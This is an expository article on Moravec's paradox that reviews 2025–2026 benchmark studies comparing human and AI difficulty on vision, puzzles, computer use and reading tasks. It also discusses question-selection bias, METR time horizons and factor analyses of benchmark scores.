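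*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models. It attributes 53% of them to perception, 41% to inferring things that the picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. This would be unlikely if the failures were random, and it suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses, so "hard for machines" has a fairly definite meaning for these tasks. It is less clear which category some failures belong to. For example, a model that counts eight eggs in a tray of nine may have overlooked one, or it may have seen all nine and miscounted.

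### Where models do better than people

The best models now do better than people on some spatial questions. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of objects on a table, taken from videos of working robots. Each question describes a movement that the photograph doesn't show, such as one object moving several centimeters to the left. The test-taker has to imagine the result and say, for example, whether the object would then be closer to the camera than another one.

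Twelve volunteers from the team's laboratory at Stanford gave 403 answers and got 77.2% right. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.9%, both at their highest reasoning settings. The table compares people with GPT-6 Astra on each kind of question.

| Question after the imagined move | People | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer? | 87.8% | 93.5% | 5.7 |
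| Which three objects are closest? | 87.2% | 95.4% | 8.2 |
| Is it to the left or right? | 86.7% | 95.0% | 8.3 |
| Is it within a given distance? | 81.0% | 88.6% | 7.6 |
| Is something hidden from view? | 73.6% | 86.7% | 13.1 |
| Is it nearer the camera? | 70.4% | 83.3% | 12.9 |
| How many objects are nearby? | 63.5% | 82.3% | 18.8 |

GPT-6 Astra also did worse on the kinds of question that people found harder. Across the seven categories, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.9, though this is a rough figure because there are few categories and the chance of guessing correctly varies from 7% to 50% among them. The model's lead still tends to grow as the questions get harder for people, but this is because people's scores fall faster than the model's, so it isn't good support for the inverse claim.

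People lost most of their points by failing to mentally update the scene after the movement. They were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% of the time when it changed the answer. Two volunteers also said it felt unnatural to judge distances in centimeters from a single picture. At a real table, a person would move their head or the cup instead.

Other features of the test may favor the models. The videos are public, so the models may have trained on them, and the people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Software that estimates depth produced the answer key, though the team rechecked by hand every question that both human participants missed and found no errors in the key.

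On a second set of questions, about simulated rooms, people scored 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2%. With only 120 human answers, that difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 420,000 similar questions about other simulated rooms. Its score rose from 46.9% to 76.3%, well above the human score. At least for this skill, a lack of suitable training was a large part of the problem, much as Physical Intelligence argued about robots.

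FlowBench refutes the idea that models are worse than people at spatial judgment in general. It doesn't contradict the tests on which people are nearly perfect, because people scored 77% on it, which means they didn't find its questions easy.

Accuracy also does not show whether models and people find the same pictures hard. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 vision models with people, using images and human answers from earlier experiments. In one task, ten people had tried to recognize objects from their silhouettes, choosing among 16 categories. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people.

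Athreya and Malladi compared the mistakes using error consistency, which measures how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong on the same picture, beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a person gets 75% of the pictures right and a model gets 80%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 60% of the pictures and both wrong on 5%, so their results would match on 65%. If the results actually match on 79%, the error consistency is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. It would be 1 if the results always matched and 0 if they matched only as often as expected by chance.

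Four of the 34 more accurate models reached the level of consistency that people have with one another. The other 30 had a median of 78% of that level. Across the models, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38, so the more accurate models tended to make somewhat more humanlike mistakes. The data therefore don't support the study's title, which suggests that models become less humanlike as they become more accurate.

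The difference is clearer in another task from the same study. People can separate only about 6 to 12 groups of colored dots on a chart before there are too many colors to handle. None of the model families had trouble at the same point, so adding colors doesn't make the task hard for machines in the same way.

### How easy is "easy for people"?

Under some definitions, a puzzle can count as easy for people even if most people fail it. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid.

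The designers meant the second version, ARC-AGI-2, to be easy for people and hard for AI. Yet a panel of more than 400 people averaged only 60%, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test*. The designers had accepted a puzzle if at least two people solved it within two attempts. If ten people try a puzzle that only a quarter of the population can solve, there is a 76% chance that at least two of them will solve it and the puzzle will qualify. Under HumanSightBench's rule, which requires all three people who try a puzzle to solve it, the chance would be less than 2%.

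Machines have now passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 contest for programs that run offline scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used a language model to write programs that transformed the grids, test them on the examples and revise them.

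These scores are weak evidence of how well machines see. A program usually receives an ARC grid as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a color, so it can read the contents of every square directly. Chess programs had the same advantage when a person typed in the position.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another, and that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the more favorable setup, and the best offline contest entry had scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

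In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had gotten past the first level. With both memory settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

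Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness, the software around the model. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the model alone. But human players remember their last move and why they made it, so the model should have a memory too when it is compared with people. Without one, it may score low only because it lost track of what it learned a minute earlier, and the low score can be mistaken for poor reasoning.

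### Questions kept because models failed them

The main weakness of these tests is that designers often chose the questions partly because models got them wrong. This guarantees a gap in the initial scores, even when people and models are equally good at the task. Suppose people and a model each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their errors at random. A designer writes 1,000 questions, keeps the 512 or so that three people all answer correctly, and then drops every question the model gets right, leaving about 102. On those questions, the people have scored 100% and the model zero. If new people and the same model then answered them, both would score about 80%.

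Real questions differ in difficulty, so part of a real gap would remain on a second try. HumanSightBench's low counting scores are probably too consistent across models to be an artifact of how the questions were selected. Its human score, however, is perfect by design, because the team rejected any question that any of the three people got wrong.

Humanity's First Exam used a milder filter. It required only that five models, given four attempts each, make at least one error on a seed question. Models that were right 97% of the time would still make at least one error in twenty attempts on 46% of questions. This helps explain why the best models score so well on a test made from questions that models had failed. The reviewers selected more strictly, keeping a question only if a leading model's failure on it would be shocking. Questions chosen this way would illustrate Moravec's paradox even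 if such failures were rare.

Choosing questions because AI fails them lowers AI scores on any kind of question. The designers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rejected questions that AI could already answer, so the first scores were low by design (University of Sydney, 2026). If a designer applied the same filter to questions for experts and questions for children, AI would score low on both, and the scores would not show whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty.

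ActiveVision and FlowBench avoid part of the problem, because programs generated their questions without checking whether models failed them. But people still chose the kinds of task, and Zhang and colleagues looked for ones that nobody could solve from a single verbal description of the picture. Their results are good evidence of a weakness, but they don't show how much of everyday seeing depends on the skill being tested.

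An unselected sample would have to start with visual tasks that nobody chose with models in mind. Researchers could give small cameras to a few hundred volunteers, pick moments of the day at random, and ask what each person had needed to see just then, such as whether the kettle was full or whether an approaching car was slowing down. They would write the questions before any model saw them and keep even the ones that people got wrong. New volunteers and several models would then answer the same questions more than once, under the same rules.

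The sample would also have to be large, because people and models would probably both do well on ordinary questions. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing 98% accuracy from 99% takes roughly 2,300 independent answers from each group.

For existing tests, it would help to know how many questions the designers dropped because they were too easy for models. Suppose HumanSightBench's 2,876 questions were selected from 10,000 that people could answer, and GPT-6 Astra could answer all the rest. It would then score about 90% on the full set, compared with 65.6% on the selected questions.

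## Do people and machines find the same tasks hard?

Moravec's paradox may have the same weakness as visual tests built from models' failures. If people mostly repeat the surprising examples, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will seem inversely related even when they are unrelated.

### The examples people remember

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both, but nobody discusses them. Researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because they make no progress on them. Soccer interests researchers because people show it can be played well, while robots still play it badly. Web search interests companies because machines are far better at it than people. Most of the examples people discuss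 therefore come from the two groups where people and machines differ.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every task has one difficulty for people and another for machines, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two are independent, so their true correlation is zero. If we discard every task that is easy for both (below 0.5) or hard for both (above 0.5), half the tasks remain, in two equal groups. One group averages 0.25 for people and 0.75 for machines, and the other averages the reverse.

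Each of these averages lies 0.25 from the overall mean of 0.5, in opposite directions for people and machines. The covariance is therefore −0.25 × 0.25, or −0.0625. The variance of each difficulty is still 1/12, or about 0.0833. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −0.75, which comes entirely from the discarding.

The negative correlation is weaker if people forget only some of the dull cases, where people and machines agree. It is about −0.61 if they remember one in ten of these cases and −0.25 if they remember half. Forgetting all of them can hide a positive correlation. For example, if people and machines agree on 80% of tasks, and tasks are spread evenly within each group, the true correlation is 0.45, but the correlation among the remembered tasks is −0.75.

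This weakens the inverse claim, which is supported mostly by a list of examples, but doesn't disprove it, since nobody has counted how many tasks belong in each group. Tasks can also move between groups. In 2026, machines solved some open problems in mathematics that had been hard for both people and machines, which made those problems new examples of the paradox.

Moravec's original claim is less open to the charge of selective examples, because he named two families of skill instead of collecting surprising cases. The robots of 1988 were worse than a one-year-old at nearly all the seeing, reaching and crawling a child does in a day, so he had little room to choose his examples of childhood skills. His adult examples, checkers and intelligence tests, were more selective. Adults also hold conversations, diagnose illnesses and run businesses, and the programs of 1988 did those things badly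 or not at all. The claim therefore holds when a child's perception and movement are compared with a few formal tasks, but not when they are compared with adult thinking in general.

### Comparing whole tasks

Before 2026, several researchers studying other questions had measured parts of the relationship between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines, though nobody had tested the whole paradox. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that nobody had ever tested it, which overlooks these partial measurements.

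*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models on the same reading tasks in five languages. The tasks involved judging whether a comment was toxic, ranking search results by relevance, or rating how similar two sentences were. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52, so models tended to do better where people did better. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

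With only 19 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Each point rests on 20 to 50 questions answered by one or two of the study's authors. Bad answer keys may also have raised the correlation, because when the official answer is arbitrary, people and models both score badly and the task looks equally hard for both. In one task, which involved naming the emotion in a short message, the two human annotators chose the same label only 52% of the time. People matched the official answers on 46% of the messages and the models on about 38%.

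El Assadi and colleagues recommend replacing that dataset and a Russian one that contains damaged texts. Without those two, the correlation between human scores and the models' average scores falls to about 0.35, which could be due to chance in a sample of 17. The study is evidence against a strong negative relationship, at least in reading tasks, but only weak evidence for a positive one.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) had a far larger human sample of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. It compared them with 22 models on vocabulary, sentence understanding, math, picture patterns, stories about other people's beliefs, and mental rotation (deciding which of two shapes is a turned version of a third).

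The children did not all see the same questions, so the researchers used an item response model to put the questions on one scale. The model is a formula for the chance of a correct answer, based on the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty δ. In its simplest form, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child one unit above it has a 73% chance. The researchers also allowed for lucky guesses.

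Across the six tasks, the models' scores correlated positively with the children's, and more strongly for more capable models. But even the best models resembled the children less than two random halves of the children resembled each other, mainly because models did very well at vocabulary and all of them were close to guessing at mental rotation.

Within each task, the correlations between individual questions were mostly positive but small. Compared with the models, children were relatively good at addition and relatively bad at fractions, while the models did worst on math questions that involved counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, but models did better with solid ones.

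The difference between flat and solid shapes means little, because models that are guessing have no real pattern of strengths. On the math task, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question in the comparison correctly, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation. A model's results can match children's difficulties only if the model gets some questions right and others wrong for reasons other than chance.

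### Comparing single questions

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report the most negative result in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of test questions. They treated the models as students and used an item response model to estimate how hard each question was for them. They then compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of steps needed.

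Most of the sets showed little or no correlation. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition math problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in a set of school math problems. Neither measure was reliable across sets, since the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in the competition problems and answer length had a correlation of −0.28 in a broad test of academic knowledge.

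Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a question hard for a model differs from what people consider hard. However, they had no data on how often people got the questions right, and used measures such as school grade instead. A question's grade level mostly reflects when the topic is taught, so an eighth-grade question about volcanoes may be easier than a fifth-grade question about fractions. They also found that the human measures did not consistently agree with one another, so these can't all be good measures of human difficulty. We would therefore expect a weak match with the models' results even if people and models struggled with the same questions.

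Researchers who recorded people's answers have found more agreement between people and models on which tasks are hard. For *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), three people tried each of 200 Dutch word puzzles, which give three clues to one word. For example, *advocaat* is a lawyer, an egg liqueur and the surname of a soccer coach. People solved 54% of the puzzles on average. GPT-4.1, an older model, solved 31% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, 50% of those that one person solved, 69% of those that two solved, and 79% of those that all three solved. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better overall, but its success rate also rose, from 72.5% on the puzzles that none of the three solved to 95.3% on those that all three solved.

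This is partly because people and models both do better with common words than with rare ones. An answer's frequency in Dutch newspapers correlated at 0.45 with the models' success and at 0.34 with people's. Van Noord and Voors describe no filter that removed puzzles because models could solve them, so this result doesn't have the main weakness of the visual tests.

*CREATE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in picture puzzles whose solution is a shared concept. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 22 of the 56 puzzles that at least one person had solved, but only 4 of the 24 that nobody had. With so few puzzles, chance could explain much of the difference.

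Two studies found exceptions that look more like the paradox. One of them, *CogToM* (2026), tests how well language models understand other minds. On most of its tasks, the models' accuracy roughly matched the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. But on the minority of tasks it classes as perception, the experts agreed every time and the models' accuracy averaged below 30%. The paper cites Moravec's paradox to describe this gap.

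Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short written answers. Hardy found that how hard an exam question was for human graders, measured by how well they agreed, had no detectable effect on how well models graded it. Some of the questions that were easiest for people to grade were the hardest for models. However, the 890 results cover only ten exam questions, which is too few to detect anything but a strong relationship between human difficulty and model performance.

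Other researchers have measured effort instead of errors, comparing how long people take on each question with how many tokens a model writes while reasoning about it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites an earlier study in which correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of reasoning task. Question length could explain such results, because people take longer and models write more when a question is long. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) removed the effect of length and still found a clear positive correlation for some models. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general relationship across models, although o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer.

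### Adding numbers and counting zeros

Economists often measure effort by paying people to do dull tasks. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models as screenshots of what a person would see. Each model tried each task 20 times, and only exact answers counted.

| Task | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
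| Find the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Turn digits into letters using a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Read 12 distorted characters | 77.4% |
| Copy nine symbols and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Complete a small Sudoku | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues point out that addition, which economists have considered demanding, is easy for models, while counting zeros, which economists consider less demanding, is hard. This seems to suggest that models have trouble with what people find easy and vice versa, but the study tested no people. Most adults can add three short numbers correctly, and many would lose their place while counting zeros among 150 digits. Sudoku, which had the lowest score, is probably one of the harder tasks for people too. Copying nine symbols is a better example of a task that is easy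 for people and hard for models.

Models also varied widely around these averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. The researchers limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, which may have hurt models that tried to read the table digit by digit. A one-line program could count the zeros without error if the digits were given as text, so much of the difficulty comes from reading them from a picture.

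### Why the correlations differ

Poor measurement explains part of the disagreement between these studies. Random error in either measure shrinks a correlation by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability for people × reliability for models)

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfect measure. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and the measure of difficulty for models has a reliability of 0.9. If the measure for people has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation should be about 0.59. If its reliability is only 0.2, the observed correlation should be about 0.30. School grades and answer lengths are probably closer to a reliability of 0.2 than the records of who solved a Dutch word puzzle are.

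The range of tasks matters just as much. Height predicts basketball skill in the general population, but much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, questions written for one exam may vary too little in difficulty to show a relationship that is clear across a wider set. None of the studies that calculated a correlation found the strong negative correlation across tasks that the inverse claim requires.

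### Human working time as a measure

The time people need for a task covers a much wider range, from a second to days. METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's first time-horizon study covered software and research tasks. In July 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to math contests, science questions, computer use, video and driving.

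METR assumes that each doubling of human working time multiplies a model's odds of failure by a fixed factor, which was about 1.8 in the original software tasks. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. METR calls the number that sets this factor the slope. The slope directly tests the inverse claim, because a positive slope means that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines.

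The slope was clearly positive for software tasks, and steepest for programming puzzles. It was weak for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. But METR used video length in place of human working time, which can be shorter because a person can skip to the relevant scene. On science questions, the slope was strong for an older model and weaker for a newer one that answered most of them correctly.

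These slopes depend on estimates of how long the tasks take people, and some of those estimates were rough. For the programming puzzles, METR used a staff member's practice times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. When only an overall score was available, as for computer use, METR assumed the same slope as for software. The computer-use results don't show that longer tasks are harder for models, because METR assumed this in calculating them.

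How long a task takes a person also explains only part of how hard it is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizons differed widely between domains. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, math contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and clicks and types, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about one to two and a half minutes. More than 75% of the failures examined on one computer-use benchmark involved inaccurate clicks. The models often had a sound plan but missed the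 button, a small-scale example of the contrast Moravec originally described.

Tesla's driving system improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR calculated this from drivers' reports of how far the car went before they had to take over. If takeovers occur at a constant rate, the car has a 50% chance of completing a drive that lasts 0.69 times the average time between them. The result is hard to compare with the others because an hour of driving is mostly the same task as ten minutes of driving, done for longer, and isn't harder for a person. Owners may also use the system only where they expect it to work. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

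### Computer use since 2025

The computer-use figures are now out of date. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark METR had used, in which tasks typically take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced it with 108 tasks that typically take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from a folder of messy receipts while new emails arrive. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of them and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

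If METR's usual slope applies, the first score implies a horizon of about 13 minutes and the second about 20 minutes. Either way, the horizon for computer use had doubled about three times in fifteen months. Software horizons had also grown quickly. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. If 16 hours is roughly right for the best software horizon at the time, the computer-use horizon was still about 50 to 75 times shorter.

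Scores on the new benchmark have also risen. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports that the agent Sai scored 73% in August and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.57%. Cross describes the 73% as a success rate, but if it includes credit for partly finished work, it should be compared with Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8%, not the 20.6% of tasks it fully completed.

By then, agents were failing for different reasons. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, they handled individual clicks and commands well, but they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They almost never completed the longest tasks, as METR's method would predict. But they also failed many tasks that were easy for people, so the time a task takes people again only partly predicted how hard it was for agents.

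### A separate scale for each kind of task

One proposal, from an online discussion of the paradox, is that each kind of task has its own scale of difficulty, covering many orders of magnitude. For people, tasks go from easy to hard within a narrow part of each scale. On a ten-point scale for recognizing objects, people might find level 8 easy and level 9 hard. On a scale for handling symbols, they might find it easy to keep track of 3 items, which would be only level 0.5, and very hard to keep track of 30, which would be only level 1.5. Machines also have a limit on each scale, and it rises as computers and methods improve.

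On this view, tasks of each kind can have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, even though the two seem to find entirely different things hard. At any given time, the machine's limit on most scales is far above or far below the human range, so the tasks in that range are either all trivial or all impossible for it. The limit only occasionally passes through the human range.

Pooling two kinds of task can hide a strong correlation between how hard people and machines find them. Suppose both kinds have the same range of difficulty for people, and people and machines rank the tasks within each kind identically. Suppose also that, among tasks people find equally hard, machines find the second kind harder by five times the width of the human range. The correlation is then 1 within each kind but only about 0.11 across all the tasks. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would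 probably accept the claim that human and machine difficulty are uncorrelated.

METR's results fit part of this proposal. In most of the domains where METR could measure how difficulty changed with task length, tasks that take people longer were harder for machines. But a two-minute task on a screen could be as hard for machines as a two-hour programming task. This gap between domains lasted as models improved, as we would expect if each domain has its own scale.

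But METR's results don't fit the idea of a narrow human band. Its software tasks take people from one second to 16 hours, a range of nearly 16 doublings, while a 50-fold gap between domains is fewer than 6 doublings. If tasks in two such domains were spread evenly over that range, with everything else as in the simple case, the pooled correlation would be about 0.85, but it would fall to about 0.3 if every task took people between one and ten minutes. The same machines could therefore produce a strong or weak correlation, depending on how much the tasks varied in length.

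Machines pass through the range of human ability slowly. In METR's usual fit, a model's success rate falls from 90% to 10% as tasks become about 160 times longer. If the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles every four months, they need almost two and a half years to go from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a fixed length. In chess, machines took about forty years to go from weak beginner to world-champion level.

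The comparison with children fits the proposal less well. Tan and colleagues found more agreement across tasks than within them, but separate scales should produce the opposite pattern. Guessing and perfect scores explain some of this result, and six tasks are too few to settle the matter. Whether the scales are separate or share some underlying ability is a question about latent factors, which are unobserved abilities that statisticians infer from scores on many tests.

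### Housework on the same scale

Almost none of these studies includes movement. The people and models read texts, chose pictures, solved puzzles or used computers. The main exceptions, both in METR's study, are Tesla's driving system and the 18 short RLBench tasks for a simulated robot. METR used the length of a demonstration as the human time for the robot tasks, and left for future work a test of whether longer robot tasks are harder for machines.

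The 2025 housework contest allows a rough comparison. The winners completed 12.4% of their attempts at simulated chores that took people about seven minutes by remote control. If METR's usual slope applied, the winners' time horizon would be about 45 seconds. GPT-5's horizon for software that year was nearly 200 times longer. People would probably do the chores faster with their own hands, which would make the robot's horizon even shorter.

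However, the slope is a guess. A better estimate would need success rates and human times for many physical tasks of different lengths. It would have to include very short tasks, such as picking up a coin or turning a key, because much of people's physical work consists of actions that last a few seconds and rarely fail. Error rates on such tasks hardly distinguish one adult from another, so researchers would have to measure how long adults take to do them or how long children take to learn them.

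## One scale of ability or several?

Each kind of task could have its own scale of difficulty and still depend on a single underlying ability, as long as whoever does better at one kind also does better at the others. Statisticians test for this by checking how closely scores on many tests rise and fall together. Most of their data come from comparing AI models with one another, which mostly suggest one dominant ability. The few analyses that include people suggest that no single ability dominates.

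### What one scale rules out

The item response model that Tan and colleagues applied to children's answers gives the chance of success, p, from the test-taker's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ. Its consequences are easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

When two test-takers with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ try a task of difficulty δ, the gap between their log-odds of success is (θ₁ − δ) − (θ₂ − δ), or θ₁ − θ₂. The difficulty cancels out, so the gap must be the same on every task.

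Suppose a person scores 95% on counting objects in pictures and 30% on graduate chemistry, while a model scores 30% and 90%. On the counting task, the log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for the person and ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.85, for the model, a gap of about +3.8. On the chemistry task, the gap is about −3.0. A single scale cannot produce both gaps, because the difference in ability, θ₁ − θ₂, would have to be both positive and negative.

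Many versions of the formula also give each task a positive slope α, which measures how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The gap is then α(θ₁ − θ₂), so its size can vary from task to task while its sign stays the same. Any formula in which a more able test-taker always has at least as good a chance of success also rules out a reversal in those chances. Luck can produce small reversals in scores on a short test, but not ones this large on tests of a hundred questions.

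Software can still fit a single scale to such data. The least-squares fit to these four log-odds puts the person slightly ahead of the model. It predicts scores of 77% and 70% for the person and 70% and 62% for the model, all far from the actual scores. Someone who saw only the two ability estimates couldn't tell that the scale fits badly.

Such reversals do occur. People averaged 96% on Zhang and colleagues' test of tangled ropes and scattered patches of grass, while the best model scored about 11%. The result is the opposite on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Highly skilled people trained in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model has scored about 95%. Different people took the two tests, but it is safe to assume that someone with a doctorate in another field can follow a rope. No single scale can therefore rank people and models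 consistently on both kinds of task, though one may still work for models alone.

### Why benchmark scores point to one ability

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general ability explained the pattern. Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, models each score as λf + ε, where f is the shared ability, λ is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on that ability), and ε is the part specific to that test. If the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If some tests correlate with each other much more strongly than the product of their loadings, the analysis needs a second factor.

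*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor, which implies that any two of them correlate at about 0.58 or more.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found much the same in a July 2026 snapshot of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, counting a model more than once if it ran with different reasoning settings. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of their variation as possible, explained 79.4% of the total. Zhu also tested for a second factor by comparing the data with random numbers in a table of the same size. The second component captured as much variation as 0.91 benchmarks, below the 1.57 needed to stand out from chance.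 The two studies aren't independent, though, because both took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

In Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. If abilities such as math and coding were unrelated, the correlation between benchmarks of different types would be near zero.

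Epoch AI combines these results into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. If GPT-4 took an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average,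 which is good for a single number per model. They say that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity.

### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after removing the general component. That component explained about half the variance, much less than in Zhu's data, perhaps because the benchmarks included videos, games and computer use. A second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that rank high on it are good at agent tasks, such as running errands in a simulated company, but weak at video questions, at VPCT (a test of predicting where a rolling ball will land) and at the hardest math. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

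This pattern fits Moravec's contrast between reasoning and seeing only loosely, because hard math is on the same side as vision, and two of the agent benchmarks require a model to read a computer screen. The pattern probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. Ho and colleagues found similar signs of specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

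Haznitrama and colleagues found a sharper exception. They gave ten models picture puzzles that involve working out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. If this holds up with more models, solving visual patterns is a partly separate ability that most benchmarks don't measure.

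Zhu tested whether extra factors improve prediction. He hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their simple average or three factors. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was probably not due to chance, and three factors also did better on most of the other benchmarks. But this advantage appeared only when Zhu used linear formulas. With methods based on decision trees, which fit the data less well, the average did better.

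Prediction and the random-number check gave different answers because a second factor has to be large to pass the random-number check with 96 configurations, while even a small one can make predictions slightly better. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using far more data, with answers to individual questions from over 4,000 open models. With one general factor, the predicted chance of success was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one in 90% of random pairs. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. However, a factor tied to one benchmark may reflect the format of its questions instead of a distinct ability.

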